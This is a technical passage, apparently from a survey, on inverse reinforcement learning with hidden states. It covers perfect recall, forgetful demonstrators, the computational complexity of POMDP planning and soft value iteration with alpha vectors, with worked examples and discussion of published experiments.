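The slides explain the change of variables similarly. A player's expected payoff is a sum of products of move probabilities, which is awkward to optimise. Giving each product its own variable makes the payoff linear in that player's variables. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of the same sequence without its last move then recovers the probability of that move. This step requires perfect recall, which means that a player who cannot tell two situations apart must have made the same moves on the way to both. Without it, one move probability would have two different denominators.

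Apart from the entropy term, then, the learner's forward problem is a one-player game in sequence form.

### Remembering one's own random actions

Kuhn's definition requires players to remember their own choices as well as what they saw. A demonstrator who remembers all its observations doesn't also need to remember its choices if its policy is deterministic, because it can work out what it did from the policy and what it saw.

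A soft policy gives every action a positive probability, so the demonstrator cannot reconstruct its actions in this way. It needs to know its past actions because the prediction step of the belief update depends on them.

Suppose a robot knows that it is in the middle of three cells that look alike. It steps left with probability 0.7 and right otherwise, and its motor never fails. If it remembers which way it stepped, it knows where it is, but if it forgets, it can only assign probability 0.7 to the left cell and 0.3 to the right one. These are the robot's own action probabilities, so its belief depends on its policy.

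For such a demonstrator, the learner must recompute the beliefs whenever the weights change, rather than once at the start of the fitting loop. New weights imply a new policy, which changes the beliefs, and the policy in turn depends on the beliefs.

### The key in the drawer

A small example shows how much goes wrong without perfect recall. Every evening a person puts a key in the left or the right drawer, and every morning opens one drawer to look for it. In the recorded data, they open the correct drawer 90 percent of the time. The only feature counts how often the two choices agree, so the person has no preference for either drawer.

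Suppose first that the person remembers the evening. The maximum causal entropy policy puts the key in each drawer with probability 0.5 and in the morning opens the same drawer with probability 0.9. The causal entropy is $0.693+0.325=1.018$ nats, and no other policy reaches it.

Now suppose that the person forgets the evening's choice completely. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing the left drawer in the evening and $q$ the probability of choosing it in the morning. The two choices are independent, so the constraint becomes

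$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.9.$$

Tossing a coin in the evening no longer works, because the morning choice would then be right only half the time. The person must instead favor the same drawer both times. Two policies reach the highest causal entropy, 0.413 nats. One chooses the left drawer with probability 0.947 both times, and the other chooses it with probability 0.053 both times. Their average, $p=q=0.5$, finds the key only 50 percent of the time, which breaks the constraint. The set of allowed policies is therefore not convex, and the maximum is not unique.

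The person could still toss one coin in advance and adopt the left habit or the right habit accordingly. This gives 90 percent agreement and uses both drawers equally, which no behavioural strategy without memory can match. Kuhn's theorem leaves room for this kind of counterexample. However, the person has to remember the coin toss in the morning. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994) examines this issue and finds that, without perfect recall, a strategy may contain information beyond what the rules of the game give the player.

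Backward recursion fails as well. Let $\theta$ be the weight on finding the key. In the morning, opening the left drawer is worth $\theta p$ and opening the right one $\theta(1-p)$, so the soft policy is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(2p-1)}}.$$

The morning's policy depends on $p$, which a backward recursion has not yet computed. The same reasoning for the evening gives $p$ in terms of $q$. The two equations must be solved together and can have several solutions. For $\theta=3.23$, both habits are solutions, and so is the coin-tossing policy $p=q=0.5$. The habits are the best policies, with an objective of 3.32. The coin-tossing policy scores 3.00 and is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although better policies lie nearby. A gradient method that started from uniform probabilities would never leave it. The fitting loop would then get 50 percent agreement instead of 90 and keep raising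 the weight forever.

| | Remembers the evening | Forgets the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Highest causal entropy (nats) | 1.018 | 0.413 |
| Number of policies that reach it | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on finding the key | 2.20 | 3.23 |

The log-loss guarantee also fails. A learner who forecasts the left habit loses 0.41 nats if the person has that habit and 5.58 nats if the person has the right habit, and the learner cannot tell which from the agreement rate. A forecast that gives each habit a 50 percent chance is much safer, because it loses 1.018 nats in either case. This mixture puts probability 0.45 on left-left and on right-right, and 0.05 on each mismatch, which is exactly the forecast for a person who remembers. In this problem, a learner who only wants protection against the worst case therefore gains nothing from knowing that the person forgets.

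The difficulty comes from the product $pq$. With recall, $x(\text{left},\text{left})$ is a separate variable that the learner can set independently of the probability that left follows right, but without recall the same $q$ applies after both evening choices. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) generalises this by showing that one-player games with imperfect recall correspond to polynomials in several variables, with perfect-recall games as a special subclass.

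*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) goes in the reverse direction, constructing a decision problem from a polynomial. For example, maximising $2xy-x^2$ with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 becomes a problem in which chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. The player goes left with probability $x$ at an $x$-choice and $y$ at a $y$-choice. If chance picks the first term, the player makes an $x$-choice and then a $y$-choice, and the payoff is 4 for going left both times. If it picks the second, the player makes the $x$-choice twice, without knowing which time it is, and the payoff is $-2$ for going left both times. All other outcomes have a payoff of 0. The expected payoff is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot4xy-\tfrac12\cdot2x^2=2xy-x^2$. A forgetful demonstrator's problem can thus have as many local maxima and minima as a polynomial can, which also makes it hard to solve in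 general.

Without perfect recall, the exact probability for the left habit is $(1+\sqrt{0.8})/2$, which is irrational even though the constraint contains only simple fractions. Koller and Megiddo (1992) showed in *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form* that the safest behavioural strategy of a player with imperfect recall may also require irrational numbers.

### Demonstrators who forget

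People and animals forget, so the assumption of perfect recall is false for many of the demonstrators researchers want to study, but modellers mostly make it anyway. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* observes that behavioural game theory usually models humans as having perfect recall, despite our obviously imperfect memory.

A demonstrator can also lack perfect recall even when nobody forgets anything. Thompson suggested in 1952 that a "player" might be a team whose members can neither agree on a common plan beforehand nor communicate enough during play. A hospital ward is a plausible example. If the night doctor does not learn what the day doctor tried, the ward lacks perfect recall, however good both doctors' memories are. A learner who works from the ward's complete log could easily miss this, since the log contains everything each doctor did.

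Perfect recall may be a fair approximation when the demonstrator keeps good notes or when old information soon becomes irrelevant. It is a poor one when the demonstrator must coordinate with its own earlier choices, as in the example with the key.

One remedy is to include the limited memory in the model. A *finite-state controller* has a fixed number of memory states. At each step it chooses an action at random, with probabilities that depend on its memory state and the latest observation, and then moves to a new memory state. Djeumou and colleagues treat each pair of a hidden state and a memory state as one state of a larger POMDP, in which the controller becomes a policy without memory. The person who forgets the key has one memory state in the morning and would need only two to remember the drawer.

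The model can then represent forgetting properly, but the learner gives up convexity. For Djeumou and colleagues, the expected number of times the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\nu(s,a)=\mu(s)\sum_o P(o\mid s)\,\sigma(a\mid o),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$, with later visits discounted, and $\sigma$ is the policy. Both are unknown and they multiply each other, just as $p$ and $q$ do in the drawer problem. Their algorithm accordingly guarantees only a locally optimal policy. If the learner also has to find out how the memory changes, another ambiguity appears, because swapping the labels of two memory states gives a different controller with identical behaviour.

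The learner must also assume how much the demonstrator remembers, which the record rarely shows directly. This assumption affects the inferred reward. For the same 90 percent agreement, the weight on finding the key is 3.23 with one memory state and 2.20 with two. The learner cannot choose the number of states by fit alone, because a model with more memory usually fits better whether or not the demonstrator has that memory.

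The easier remedy is to keep assuming perfect recall and treat forgetting as part of the randomness that the soft policy already allows. This has some merit, because the fitted policy matches the demonstrator's average features whatever caused the mistakes, provided that some policy with full recall can match them. Ziebart and colleagues make a similar point with a simulated helicopter. They sampled noisy actions from a controller that was optimal for hovering and recorded five flights of 100 steps. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, did badly because no optimal flight under any cost function matched the features of the noisy demonstrations. The maximum causal entropy model matched the demonstrated performance by design, and the best controller for its estimated costs often performed better than the demonstrations.

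But forgetting is more systematic than the helicopter's errors, which were random disturbances to single actions. Forgetting makes different decisions depend on one another, and a demonstrator can plan around it.

Suppose a person forgets where they put a key and gives finding it a weight of 1.5. For any weight up to 2, the best policy without recall is to choose at random both when putting the key away and when looking for it, because favoring one place would reduce entropy by more than it increased expected reward. The person then finds the key half the time, so a learner that assumes perfect recall estimates the weight as zero. When the true weight is 3.23, the learner estimates 2.20.

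Richer features can make this worse. Suppose the learner also counts how often the person uses the left drawer, and the person has the left habit. The evening and morning choices are independent, and each is left with probability 0.947. A model with perfect recall fits these choices exactly, with a weight of 2.89 on each use of the left drawer and zero on finding the key. These weights wrongly represent the habit, which compensates for poor memory, as a preference for the left drawer.

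The noise interpretation also doesn't explain why people write reminders. Suppose a note would let the person look up in the morning where the key is. With a weight of 3.23, the note raises the soft objective from 3.32 to 3.96, so a forgetful person would give up to 0.64 units of reward for it. The note adds no information for someone who remembers, so a learner that assumes perfect recall would have to infer that the person finds writing notes rewarding in itself.

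The learner can detect some of these errors by keeping each person's runs separate. Suppose half the members of a household have the left habit and half the right. Their pooled runs look exactly like those of one person who picks a drawer at random and remembers it. With separate records, the learner can tell the two cases apart by looking at the mornings after an unusual choice. When the key is in the right drawer, a person with the left habit who has forgotten still opens the left drawer about 95 percent of the time, whereas a person who remembers does so only 10 percent of the time.

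If a person's morning choice depends on where they put the key, they must have remembered something. If it does not, they may have forgotten, or they may like the left drawer and not care about the key. More records of the same kind cannot separate these two explanations, but an experiment that gives both people a note each evening can. The person who only likes the left drawer will carry on as before, while the model predicts that the forgetful one will start using both drawers equally and find the key 96 percent of the time.

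## How hard the computation is

Perfect recall makes the hidden-state problem convex, and standard algorithms solve convex problems in time that grows as a modest power of the number of variables. But this problem has a separate variable for every possible history and action, so solving it can still take a long time.

### Counting histories

Suppose the demonstrator has 3 actions and receives one of 2 observations before each action. Each step then multiplies the number of possible histories by 6. A run of 10 steps has $6^{10}=60{,}466{,}176$ possible histories, each with its own variable $x(h_{10},a_{10})$, and a run of 20 steps has about 3.7 quadrillion. With two hidden states, the model is still only a short list of probabilities and rewards, and going from 10 steps to 20 changes only the number of steps in its description. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the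 convex program therefore takes time exponential in the length of the run.

The soft value recursion doesn't need a general convex solver, but it still visits every history once. At a billion histories per second, 10 steps take less than a tenth of a second and 20 steps take 42 days. With 1,000 visible states, the same recursion computes only 20,000 soft values over 20 steps.

The recursion takes 42 days for one setting of the reward weights, and the fitting loop repeats it after every update. A hundred updates would take more than 11 years, not counting the time to compute expected features.

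Processing the recorded runs adds almost no computation. Computing the beliefs for 100 runs of 20 steps each takes 2,000 belief updates. The recursion takes a lot of computation because it has to evaluate everything the demonstrator might have seen and done instead.

Histories with equal beliefs have equal soft values, so the learner could work with a grid of beliefs instead of histories. If probabilities are multiples of 0.01, the grid has 101 beliefs for two hidden states, but about 4.3 trillion for ten. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) uses the standard names *curse of history* for the exponential growth in the number of histories and *curse of dimensionality* for the exponential growth of the belief grid with the number of states.

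### Why no algorithm is fast on every problem

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no clever algorithm can avoid both curses in general. It sorts problems into classes:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of their description.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.
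- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe all three are different. A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in the class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon planning is in P when states are visible and PSPACE-complete when they are hidden. The hidden-state result applies when the model is written out as tables, the horizon is at most polynomial in their size, and policies can use the whole history. According to Dobson and colleagues, exact planning stays PSPACE-hard even if the dynamics are the same at every step and the observations are noiseless.

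Showing that the problem is in PSPACE is the easy half of the proof. A computer can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch and some running totals in memory. This takes exponential time but little space.

The hardness proof builds a planning problem from a logical formula. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a game in which the formula's variables are set to true or false one after another, some by the planner and the others at random. The planner sees every value. It must then give the values again as the process goes through the formula, and it receives a reward only if these answers make the formula true.

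The planner could cheat by giving different answers the second time. Storing the whole assignment in the hidden state would prevent this but would take exponentially many states, so the process stores only one randomly chosen variable and its value. The planner cannot see which variable is stored, and an answer that contradicts the stored value ends the game permanently. Lusena and colleagues repeat the game many times, so a planner that cheats risks losing all later rewards. To do well, the planner has to remember the full assignment and have a good reply to every sequence of random choices, and deciding whether it can do so is PSPACE-complete.

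Approximation is hard too. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the best expected reward to within any fixed percentage error below 100. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) prove in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some problems have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description, so even writing down a good policy may be infeasible.

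These are worst-case results. Lusena and colleagues point out that fast algorithms may still find good policies for many individual problems, and a car's fault network is unlikely to encode a difficult logic puzzle. In the hardest cases, the demonstrator may not solve the problem either. A mechanic facing a problem that no fast algorithm can solve is probably not following the exact soft policy, so computing that policy exactly might not help the learner predict what the mechanic does.

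### Soft values are no easier in the worst case

A short argument shows that the maximum causal entropy model does not make the forward problem easier in the worst case, even though the model does not require an optimal policy and its value function is smoother than the ordinary one.

Let $V^*(r)$ be the ordinary optimal value for a reward $r$, and $V(r)$ the soft value. With $T$ decisions and $k$ actions, the soft value is at least $V^*(r)$ and at most $V^*(r)+T\log k$. Now multiply every reward by a number $c$. The ordinary value grows by the same factor, but the most that entropy can add is still $T\log k$. Dividing by $c$ gives

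$$V^*(r)\;\le\;\frac{V(cr)}{c}\;\le\;V^*(r)+\frac{T\log k}{c}.$$

For large $c$, the scaled soft value is therefore almost exactly the ordinary value. In the two-door problem the ordinary value is 0.6, and $V(cr)/c$ is 0.950 for $c=1$, 0.605 for $c=3$ and 0.600 for $c=10$.

A fast algorithm for soft values would thus give a fast algorithm for ordinary planning. A moderate scaling factor is enough because, as Golowich and colleagues note, finding the ordinary value to within a constant error is already PSPACE-hard when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the allowed error is 0.1, with 100 decisions and 3 actions. Entropy can add at most 110 nats, so $c=2{,}200$ reduces its contribution to at most 0.05 and leaves 0.05 for the algorithm's own error. Writing down the larger rewards takes only about 11 more binary digits each. A polynomial-time algorithm for soft values would therefore imply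 that P equals PSPACE. Lusena and colleagues use the same kind of scaling in ordinary planning to make a fixed additive error negligible.

The same argument applies to the gradient that the fitting loop needs. The soft policy for $cr$ has an expected reward under $r$ within $T\log k/c$ of the optimum. If $r$ is one of the features, an algorithm that computes expected features therefore also approximates the ordinary value. Fast sampling from the soft policy would be nearly as powerful, since the learner could average the rewards over many simulated runs.

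These cases are just as hard when rewards stay between 0 and 1, because repeating a small reward over many steps can replace a single large one. Each original step becomes 2,200 steps, and only the first action counts. After that action, the state stays fixed and the same reward repeats. The later actions have no effect, so they add a known constant to the soft value.

Softness does make the computation easier when the total reward at stake is very small. The policy is then almost uniform, so the learner can estimate the policy's expected features by simulating random actions. But a demonstrator who acts almost at random also reveals little about the reward.

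### Limited memory

The policy of a demonstrator with a few memory states fits in a small table, but finding the best such policy is still hard. It is hard even for deterministic *memoryless* policies, which choose each action from the latest observation alone. Deciding whether any such policy can earn a positive expected reward is NP-complete, even if no reward is negative. Lusena and colleagues sketch the proof, which is due to Littman in 1994.

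The proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true. The process goes through the formula and shows the demonstrator the name of each variable, but not where it occurs. The demonstrator's action sets the variable to true or false. Without memory, the demonstrator must give a variable the same value every time it appears. The reward comes at the end and only if the whole formula is true, so any policy that earns a reward gives an assignment that makes the formula true.

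The maximum causal entropy model uses randomised policies, which can do better than deterministic ones of the same size. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) prove that optimising randomised policies over an infinite horizon with discounting is NP-hard even for "blind" controllers, which use the same action probabilities at every step regardless of past or present observations. Memoryless policies and larger finite-state controllers include blind controllers as special cases, so they are at least as hard to optimise.

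In the construction, a blind controller repeatedly picks a node in a network and is penalized whenever the new node is the same as the last one or directly linked to it. The best strategy is to spread the picks evenly over a largest set of nodes with no links between them. If this set has $m$ nodes, the average penalty is $1/m$ plus a known constant, and finding $m$ is a classic NP-hard problem.

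The soft version is also hard, by a scaling argument. In a network with $n$ nodes, entropy adds at most $\log n$ per pick, while any two distinct possible values of $1/m$ differ by more than $1/n^2$. We can therefore recover $m$ from the soft optimum after multiplying the costs by $n^2\log n$.

The problem for blind controllers is in PSPACE, but it may not be in NP, because the best probabilities can involve square roots. Vlassis and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number. That decision can require a great many digits, because the sum can be extremely close to the whole number.

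They also find an easy case, in which every action is as likely to lead from one state to another as to lead back, and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there. The expected reward is then a convex function of the action probabilities, so the best policy always repeats a single action and can be found by trying each one. This argument no longer holds when entropy is added, because entropy is concave. The sum is generally neither convex nor concave, and its maximum can lie anywhere in the set of policies.

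A policy on histories may also have a compact description, such as a short computer program. For finite runs, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that calculating the exact expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A learner rarely needs the exact value, though, and can estimate it by simulating the policy. Choosing the best small policy is harder than evaluating one, but probably easier than choosing among all policies on histories.

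### Runs without an end

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that whether some policy exceeds a given threshold over an infinite run is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however much time it has. This holds for discounted rewards, undiscounted total rewards, average rewards and the probability of avoiding certain states.

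The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and move between states at random. No algorithm can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. A planner who receives no useful observations faces the same problem, with actions in place of symbols.

For discounted rewards, this result is compatible with the fact that repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equation approaches the right value at a known rate. A threshold question requires an exact comparison, and if the value equals the threshold, no approximation can settle it. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), accordingly extends the result to approximation only for undiscounted objectives. The scaling argument always leaves a small error, so it does not prove undecidability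 for soft values.

If the learner uses discounting and accepts a small error, it can cut the run off after enough steps. With 3 actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, 73 steps guarantee an error below 0.01 in the soft value. But with 2 possible observations, there are more than $10^{56}$ histories of that length, so the size of the problem is still the practical obstacle.

### Few reachable beliefs

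Short runs are tractable because they have few histories, and some longer ones are tractable because many histories lead to the same belief. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-door problem may listen up to nine times before opening a door. After nine sounds there are 512 possible histories, but the belief depends only on how many more sounds came from the left than from the right, so there are only 10 possible beliefs. The soft recursion needs one value for each possible belief at each step.

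Beliefs do not have to coincide exactly. If each step's reward varies by at most $R$, the soft values of two beliefs with $T$ decisions left satisfy

$$|V(b)-V(b')|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,T\,(R+\log k)\sum_s|b(s)-b'(s)|.$$

This follows because the value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief, and the plan's total reward and entropy can differ between two hidden states by at most $T(R+\log k)$. The learner can therefore use one value for a cluster of similar beliefs and bound the error. For ordinary planning, Dobson and colleagues credit Hsu and colleagues (2007) with an efficient method for problems where a few clusters cover every belief the demonstrator can reach.

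The computation is easier for several kinds of problem. If the start and the dynamics are deterministic, the demonstrator always knows the state, so each sequence of actions leads to one belief and each state has only one belief. If the only hidden quantity is a fixed type, such as which of two illnesses a patient has, the belief is a single number and a fine grid covers it. Burago and colleagues (1996) gave a polynomial-time approximation for problems with noiseless observations that each narrow the state down to a few possibilities. Golowich and colleagues consider this condition restrictive because it rules out even a sensor that occasionally fails.

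### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

A different kind of structure makes some problems with infinitely many states easy. Suppose the state is a list of continuous quantities, such as a drone's position and speed, the next state and the observation are linear functions of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. If the starting belief is Gaussian, all later beliefs are too, and the belief update is the Kalman filter, which computes their means and covariances. The covariance does not depend on what the demonstrator sees or does, so the learner can compute it in advance, and only the mean distinguishes one history from another.

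One step of the soft recursion shows what happens to the policy. Let the demonstrator believe that $s$ has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, let the action $a$ move it to $s+a$ plus noise with variance $\nu^2$, and let the reward be $-w(s')^2-ua^2$ for the new state $s'$. Then

$$Q(m,a)=-w\big((m+a)^2+\sigma^2+\nu^2\big)-ua^2.$$

The soft policy is proportional to $e^{Q}$, so it is Gaussian in $a$ with mean $-\frac{w}{w+u}m$ and variance $\frac{1}{2(w+u)}$. For $w=2$, $u=0.5$ and a believed position of 3, the demonstrator moves by $-2.4$ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45. This average is the optimal action for someone who knows the position is 3. The soft value is again quadratic in $m$, so each step of the backward recursion needs only a few coefficients, however many histories there are.

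Ziebart and colleagues give the closed form for visible states. In *Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems*, Chen and Ziebart (2015) extend the approach to hidden states and show that its predictions are closely related to the optimal control laws. They test it on synthetic and real data.

Under this simplification, no action changes the covariance, so the demonstrator never has a reason to gather information, and the model cannot represent a choice like listening at the two doors. The closed form no longer applies when the covariance depends on what the demonstrator does, for example if a drone's camera works better close to the ground or a person's senses are less accurate for large movements.

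### Informative sensors

Planning can also become easier if observations are informative enough to make old history irrelevant. Golowich and colleagues call a sensor *observable* if different beliefs about the state always imply noticeably different predictions about the observation. For some $\omega>0$ and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, it must satisfy

$$\sum_o\Big|\sum_s P(o\mid s)\,\big(b(s)-b'(s)\big)\Big|\;\ge\;\omega\sum_s|b(s)-b'(s)|.$$

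A sound that is right 85 percent of the time has $\omega=0.7$. The condition does not restrict the dynamics, which helps because a designer usually cannot change them but can often add a better sensor.

If the condition holds at every step, the belief update quickly forgets where it started. Take the true belief and a uniform one, and update both with the same actions and observations. With $n$ states, the expected difference between them after $t$ steps is at most $n(1-\omega^4)^t$. A planner can therefore start from a uniform belief and use only a recent window of the history. With $k$ actions, $m$ observations and $T$ decisions, this gives a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time

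$$T\,(mk)^{C\log(nT/\varepsilon)/\omega^4},$$

where $C$ is a constant. For fixed $\omega$ this is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows only like a logarithm. For a problem of size 1,000, $n^3$ is a billion, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Golowich and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm is impossible, even for fixed $\omega$, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving satisfiability problems takes exponential time.

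The guarantee describes growth and is of little direct use for computing. For two states and $\omega=0.7$, the bound requires a window of 20 steps to bring the expected difference below 0.01. With 3 actions and 2 observations, there are 3.7 quadrillion such windows, although beliefs may well converge much faster than the bound guarantees.

Golowich and colleagues prove, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that planning can still take exponential time if the sensor is only required to distinguish any two individual states. This condition is weaker because it allows $\omega=0$. Suppose state 1 produces observation A or B with equal probability, state 2 produces C or D, state 3 produces A or C, and state 4 produces B or D. Any two states have clearly different observation distributions, but a demonstrator evenly split between states 1 and 2 expects all four observations with equal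 probability, as does one evenly split between states 3 and 4, so $\omega=0$.

The condition also excludes demonstrators who can choose whether to gather information. Someone at the two doors who does not listen hears silence whichever door the tiger is behind, so $\omega$ is zero at that step. This is a serious limitation for inverse reinforcement learning, because that choice is often the most revealing part of the record.

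Dobson and colleagues remove much of this limitation with a weaker condition. They call a sensor *decodable* if some rule guesses the state correctly from the latest observation with at least a fixed probability $p$, whatever the state is. When the sensor is silent at both doors, a coin toss between them is right half the time, so $p=0.5$. The four-state sensor also has $p=0.5$, since each observation can come from only two states. A linear program finds the best $p$ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best $\omega$ is NP-hard.

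The algorithm works even when old history stays relevant. If each guess of the state is right with probability at least 0.5, at least one of the last seven is right with probability above 99 percent. A planner who knew which guess was the latest correct one could start from that state and ignore everything before it. Since the planner does not know, the algorithm tracks a probability for each possible time of the latest correct guess, along with the recent actions and observations. If each guess is right with probability at least $p$, the running time is quasi-polynomial for any fixed $p$, but the exponent grows in proportion to $1/p$. Guessing at random among $n$ states gives only $p=1/n$, so the method does not help when there are many states and the sensor barely distinguishes them.

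Both algorithms are for ordinary planning. The argument about observable sensors should carry over to the soft model, because the effect of the initial belief fades under any policy, including random ones, and entropy adds at most $\log k$ to the reward at each step. Fitting would still require rerunning the algorithm for every new set of weights.

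## Approximate algorithms and their results

Exact soft values are infeasible to compute for most problems of realistic size, so a learner has to approximate the forward problem. Delecki and colleagues keep the demonstrator's beliefs but compute values at only a sample of them. Djeumou and colleagues give the demonstrator a fixed number of memory states instead of beliefs.

### Alpha vectors

Because a plan's value is linear in the belief, planners can store it as an *alpha vector* $\alpha$, which lists the plan's expected total reward for each possible true state. The value at a belief $b$ is then $\alpha\cdot b$. In the two-door problem, opening the left door has the alpha vector $(-4,2)$ and opening the right door has $(2,-4)$. The first number in each vector is for a tiger on the left.

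Exact planning can require an enormous number of these vectors. Smith and Simmons note that with $k$ actions and $m$ observations, $n$ vectors can become $k\,n^m$ in one step. With 3 actions and 2 observations, one vector can become 3, then 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million.

*Point-based value iteration* picks a finite set of beliefs and stores only vectors that are best at one of them. To update the value at a belief $b$, the planner does the following:

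1. For every action and observation, it computes the next belief and finds the stored vector with the highest value there.
2. It averages these vectors using the dynamics and sensor probabilities and adds the immediate reward, which gives one new vector per action.
3. It keeps the new vector with the highest value at $b$.

Between rounds of updates, the planner adds beliefs that are reachable from the current set but far from the beliefs already in it.

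### One set of vectors per action

A soft policy gives every action some probability, so it needs the value of every action and not just the best one. Delecki and colleagues therefore keep a separate set of vectors $\Gamma_a$ for each action, with

$$Q_a(b)=\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma_a}\alpha\cdot b,\qquad V(b)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q_a(b)/\lambda\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the entropy is also called the temperature. Step 3 is no longer necessary, because each new vector goes into the set for its own action.

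In step 1, the tangent plane to the soft value at the next belief $b'$ takes the place of a stored vector. Let $\alpha_i$ be the best vector at $b'$ in the set for action $i$. The gradient of the log-sum-exp is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\alpha_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(\alpha_i\cdot b'/\lambda)}{\sum_j\exp(\alpha_j\cdot b'/\lambda)},$$

and the weights $w_i$ are the soft policy's action probabilities at $b'$. In the two-door problem with $\lambda=1$, the weights after a sound from the left are 0.015 for the left door and 0.985 for the right. The combined vector is $(1.91,-3.91)$.

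This vector has the right slope, but its value at $b'$ is 1.04, while the soft value there is 1.115. The missing 0.077 comes from the entropy of the choice of door. Because the probabilities in a belief add up to one, adding $\lambda$ times this entropy to every entry of the vector corrects its value. The published equation and pseudocode omit this term, so a program that follows them literally includes the entropy of the current decision but not of later ones.

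In the original two-door problem, omitting the constant lowers the probability of listening only from 71.5 to 69.9 percent. When the sound is pure noise, the probability falls from 38 to 23 percent, because the soft demonstrator then listens mostly to get an extra random choice afterwards. To compute the maximum causal entropy policy, a learner should add the constant.

Once the updates have converged, the same softmax of the stored values gives the policy at any belief. The planner's initial vectors and the tangents both underestimate the true values, so adding vectors can only improve the estimate.

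For ordinary planning, Smith and Simmons describe an error bound that depends on the spacing $\delta$, the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one. If each step's reward varies by at most $R$, the accumulated error is at most $R\,\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the error can be as large as 1, while the total reward can vary by 10. They also show that the planner can sample more sparsely among beliefs that take many steps to reach, but it then needs more updates and the bound is looser.

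Delecki and colleagues leave the theory of their algorithm to future work. The spacing bound should still hold with $R+\lambda\log k$ in place of $R$ to account for entropy. Its proof needs a convex value function, an update that shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$, and a limit on what a plan can collect per step, and the soft model has all three.

### Guessing the goal from a few steps

Delecki and colleagues test their planner on a restricted form of reward inference where the demonstrator has one of two known goals. The learner first computes the beliefs from the recorded actions and observations. For each goal, it then multiplies the probabilities that the goal's policy gives to the recorded actions, and it picks the goal with the larger product. This requires solving two forward problems, one for each goal, but no fitting loop.

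In one test, the demonstrator walks through a grid to one of two places along the far walls. Delecki and colleagues generated 1,000 trajectories from ordinary point-based policies, but half the time they replaced the chosen action with a random one. The learner saw only the first five steps of each trajectory.

In the other test, a pedestrian crosses a street while a car approaches. The pedestrian sees the car's position only through a noisy sensor. The car brakes with probability 0.5 at each step while the pedestrian waits at the side, and 0.9 once the pedestrian is in the street. A careful pedestrian receives a large penalty for being hit, and a careless one receives none. The learner had to distinguish the two types using the first ten steps.

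The baseline applies a softmax to the values from ordinary planning. These values are calculated as if the demonstrator will act perfectly after the current step, while soft values allow for later mistakes. The difference is tiny in the two-door problem, where the baseline predicts listening 71.2 percent of the time and the soft policy 71.5 percent. This difference should matter more for a demonstrator who acts at random half the time.

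The soft planner did better in both tests, though Delecki and colleagues report this only as plots of true-positive against false-positive rates. On the grid, it had more true positives and fewer false ones at low temperatures, but both methods did no better than guessing at high temperatures. Its advantage was larger at the crosswalk. The comparison was fair to the baseline because the trajectories came from ordinary point-based policies, and their random steps did not follow the soft model either, since serious mistakes were as common as minor ones.

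Their explanation of the crosswalk result is less convincing. They say that the baseline assumes a single optimal behaviour, so it no longer classifies a careless pedestrian as careless after one hesitation. If so, the baseline should label too many people as careful. But six of its nine temperature settings give the same point, where both rates are low, so it labelled few people as careful, whether they were or not.

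### Planning with a wrong model

A second set of experiments tests the policies when the planner's model of the world is wrong. Delecki and colleagues trained policies on the standard tiger problem, with rewards of +10, −100 and −1 and hearing that is right 85 percent of the time, then tested them at other accuracies. They tried 30 temperatures and report the largest improvement in average return over ordinary planning, which was 0.0 at 90 percent accuracy, 11.81 at 70 percent and 22.62 at 60 percent.

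The gain probably comes from opening doors less often. With a discount factor of 0.95, an optimal demonstrator opens a door after hearing two more sounds from one side than from the other. Listening again at that point lowers the expected return by only about 0.7, so a soft policy at temperature 1 would listen again roughly a third of the time. It would almost never open a door earlier, since that lowers the expected return by more than 9. If hearing is actually right only 60 percent of the time, opening a door with a two-sound lead has an average reward of −24, while each extra listen has a reward of only −1.

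On a slippery grid with rewards of +1 and −1, the soft policy's gains over the ordinary policy were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06 when the true chance of slipping was 10, 30 and 50 percent and the planner assumed it was zero. The ordinary policy always took a short route between failure cells, while the soft policy sometimes took a longer route around them.

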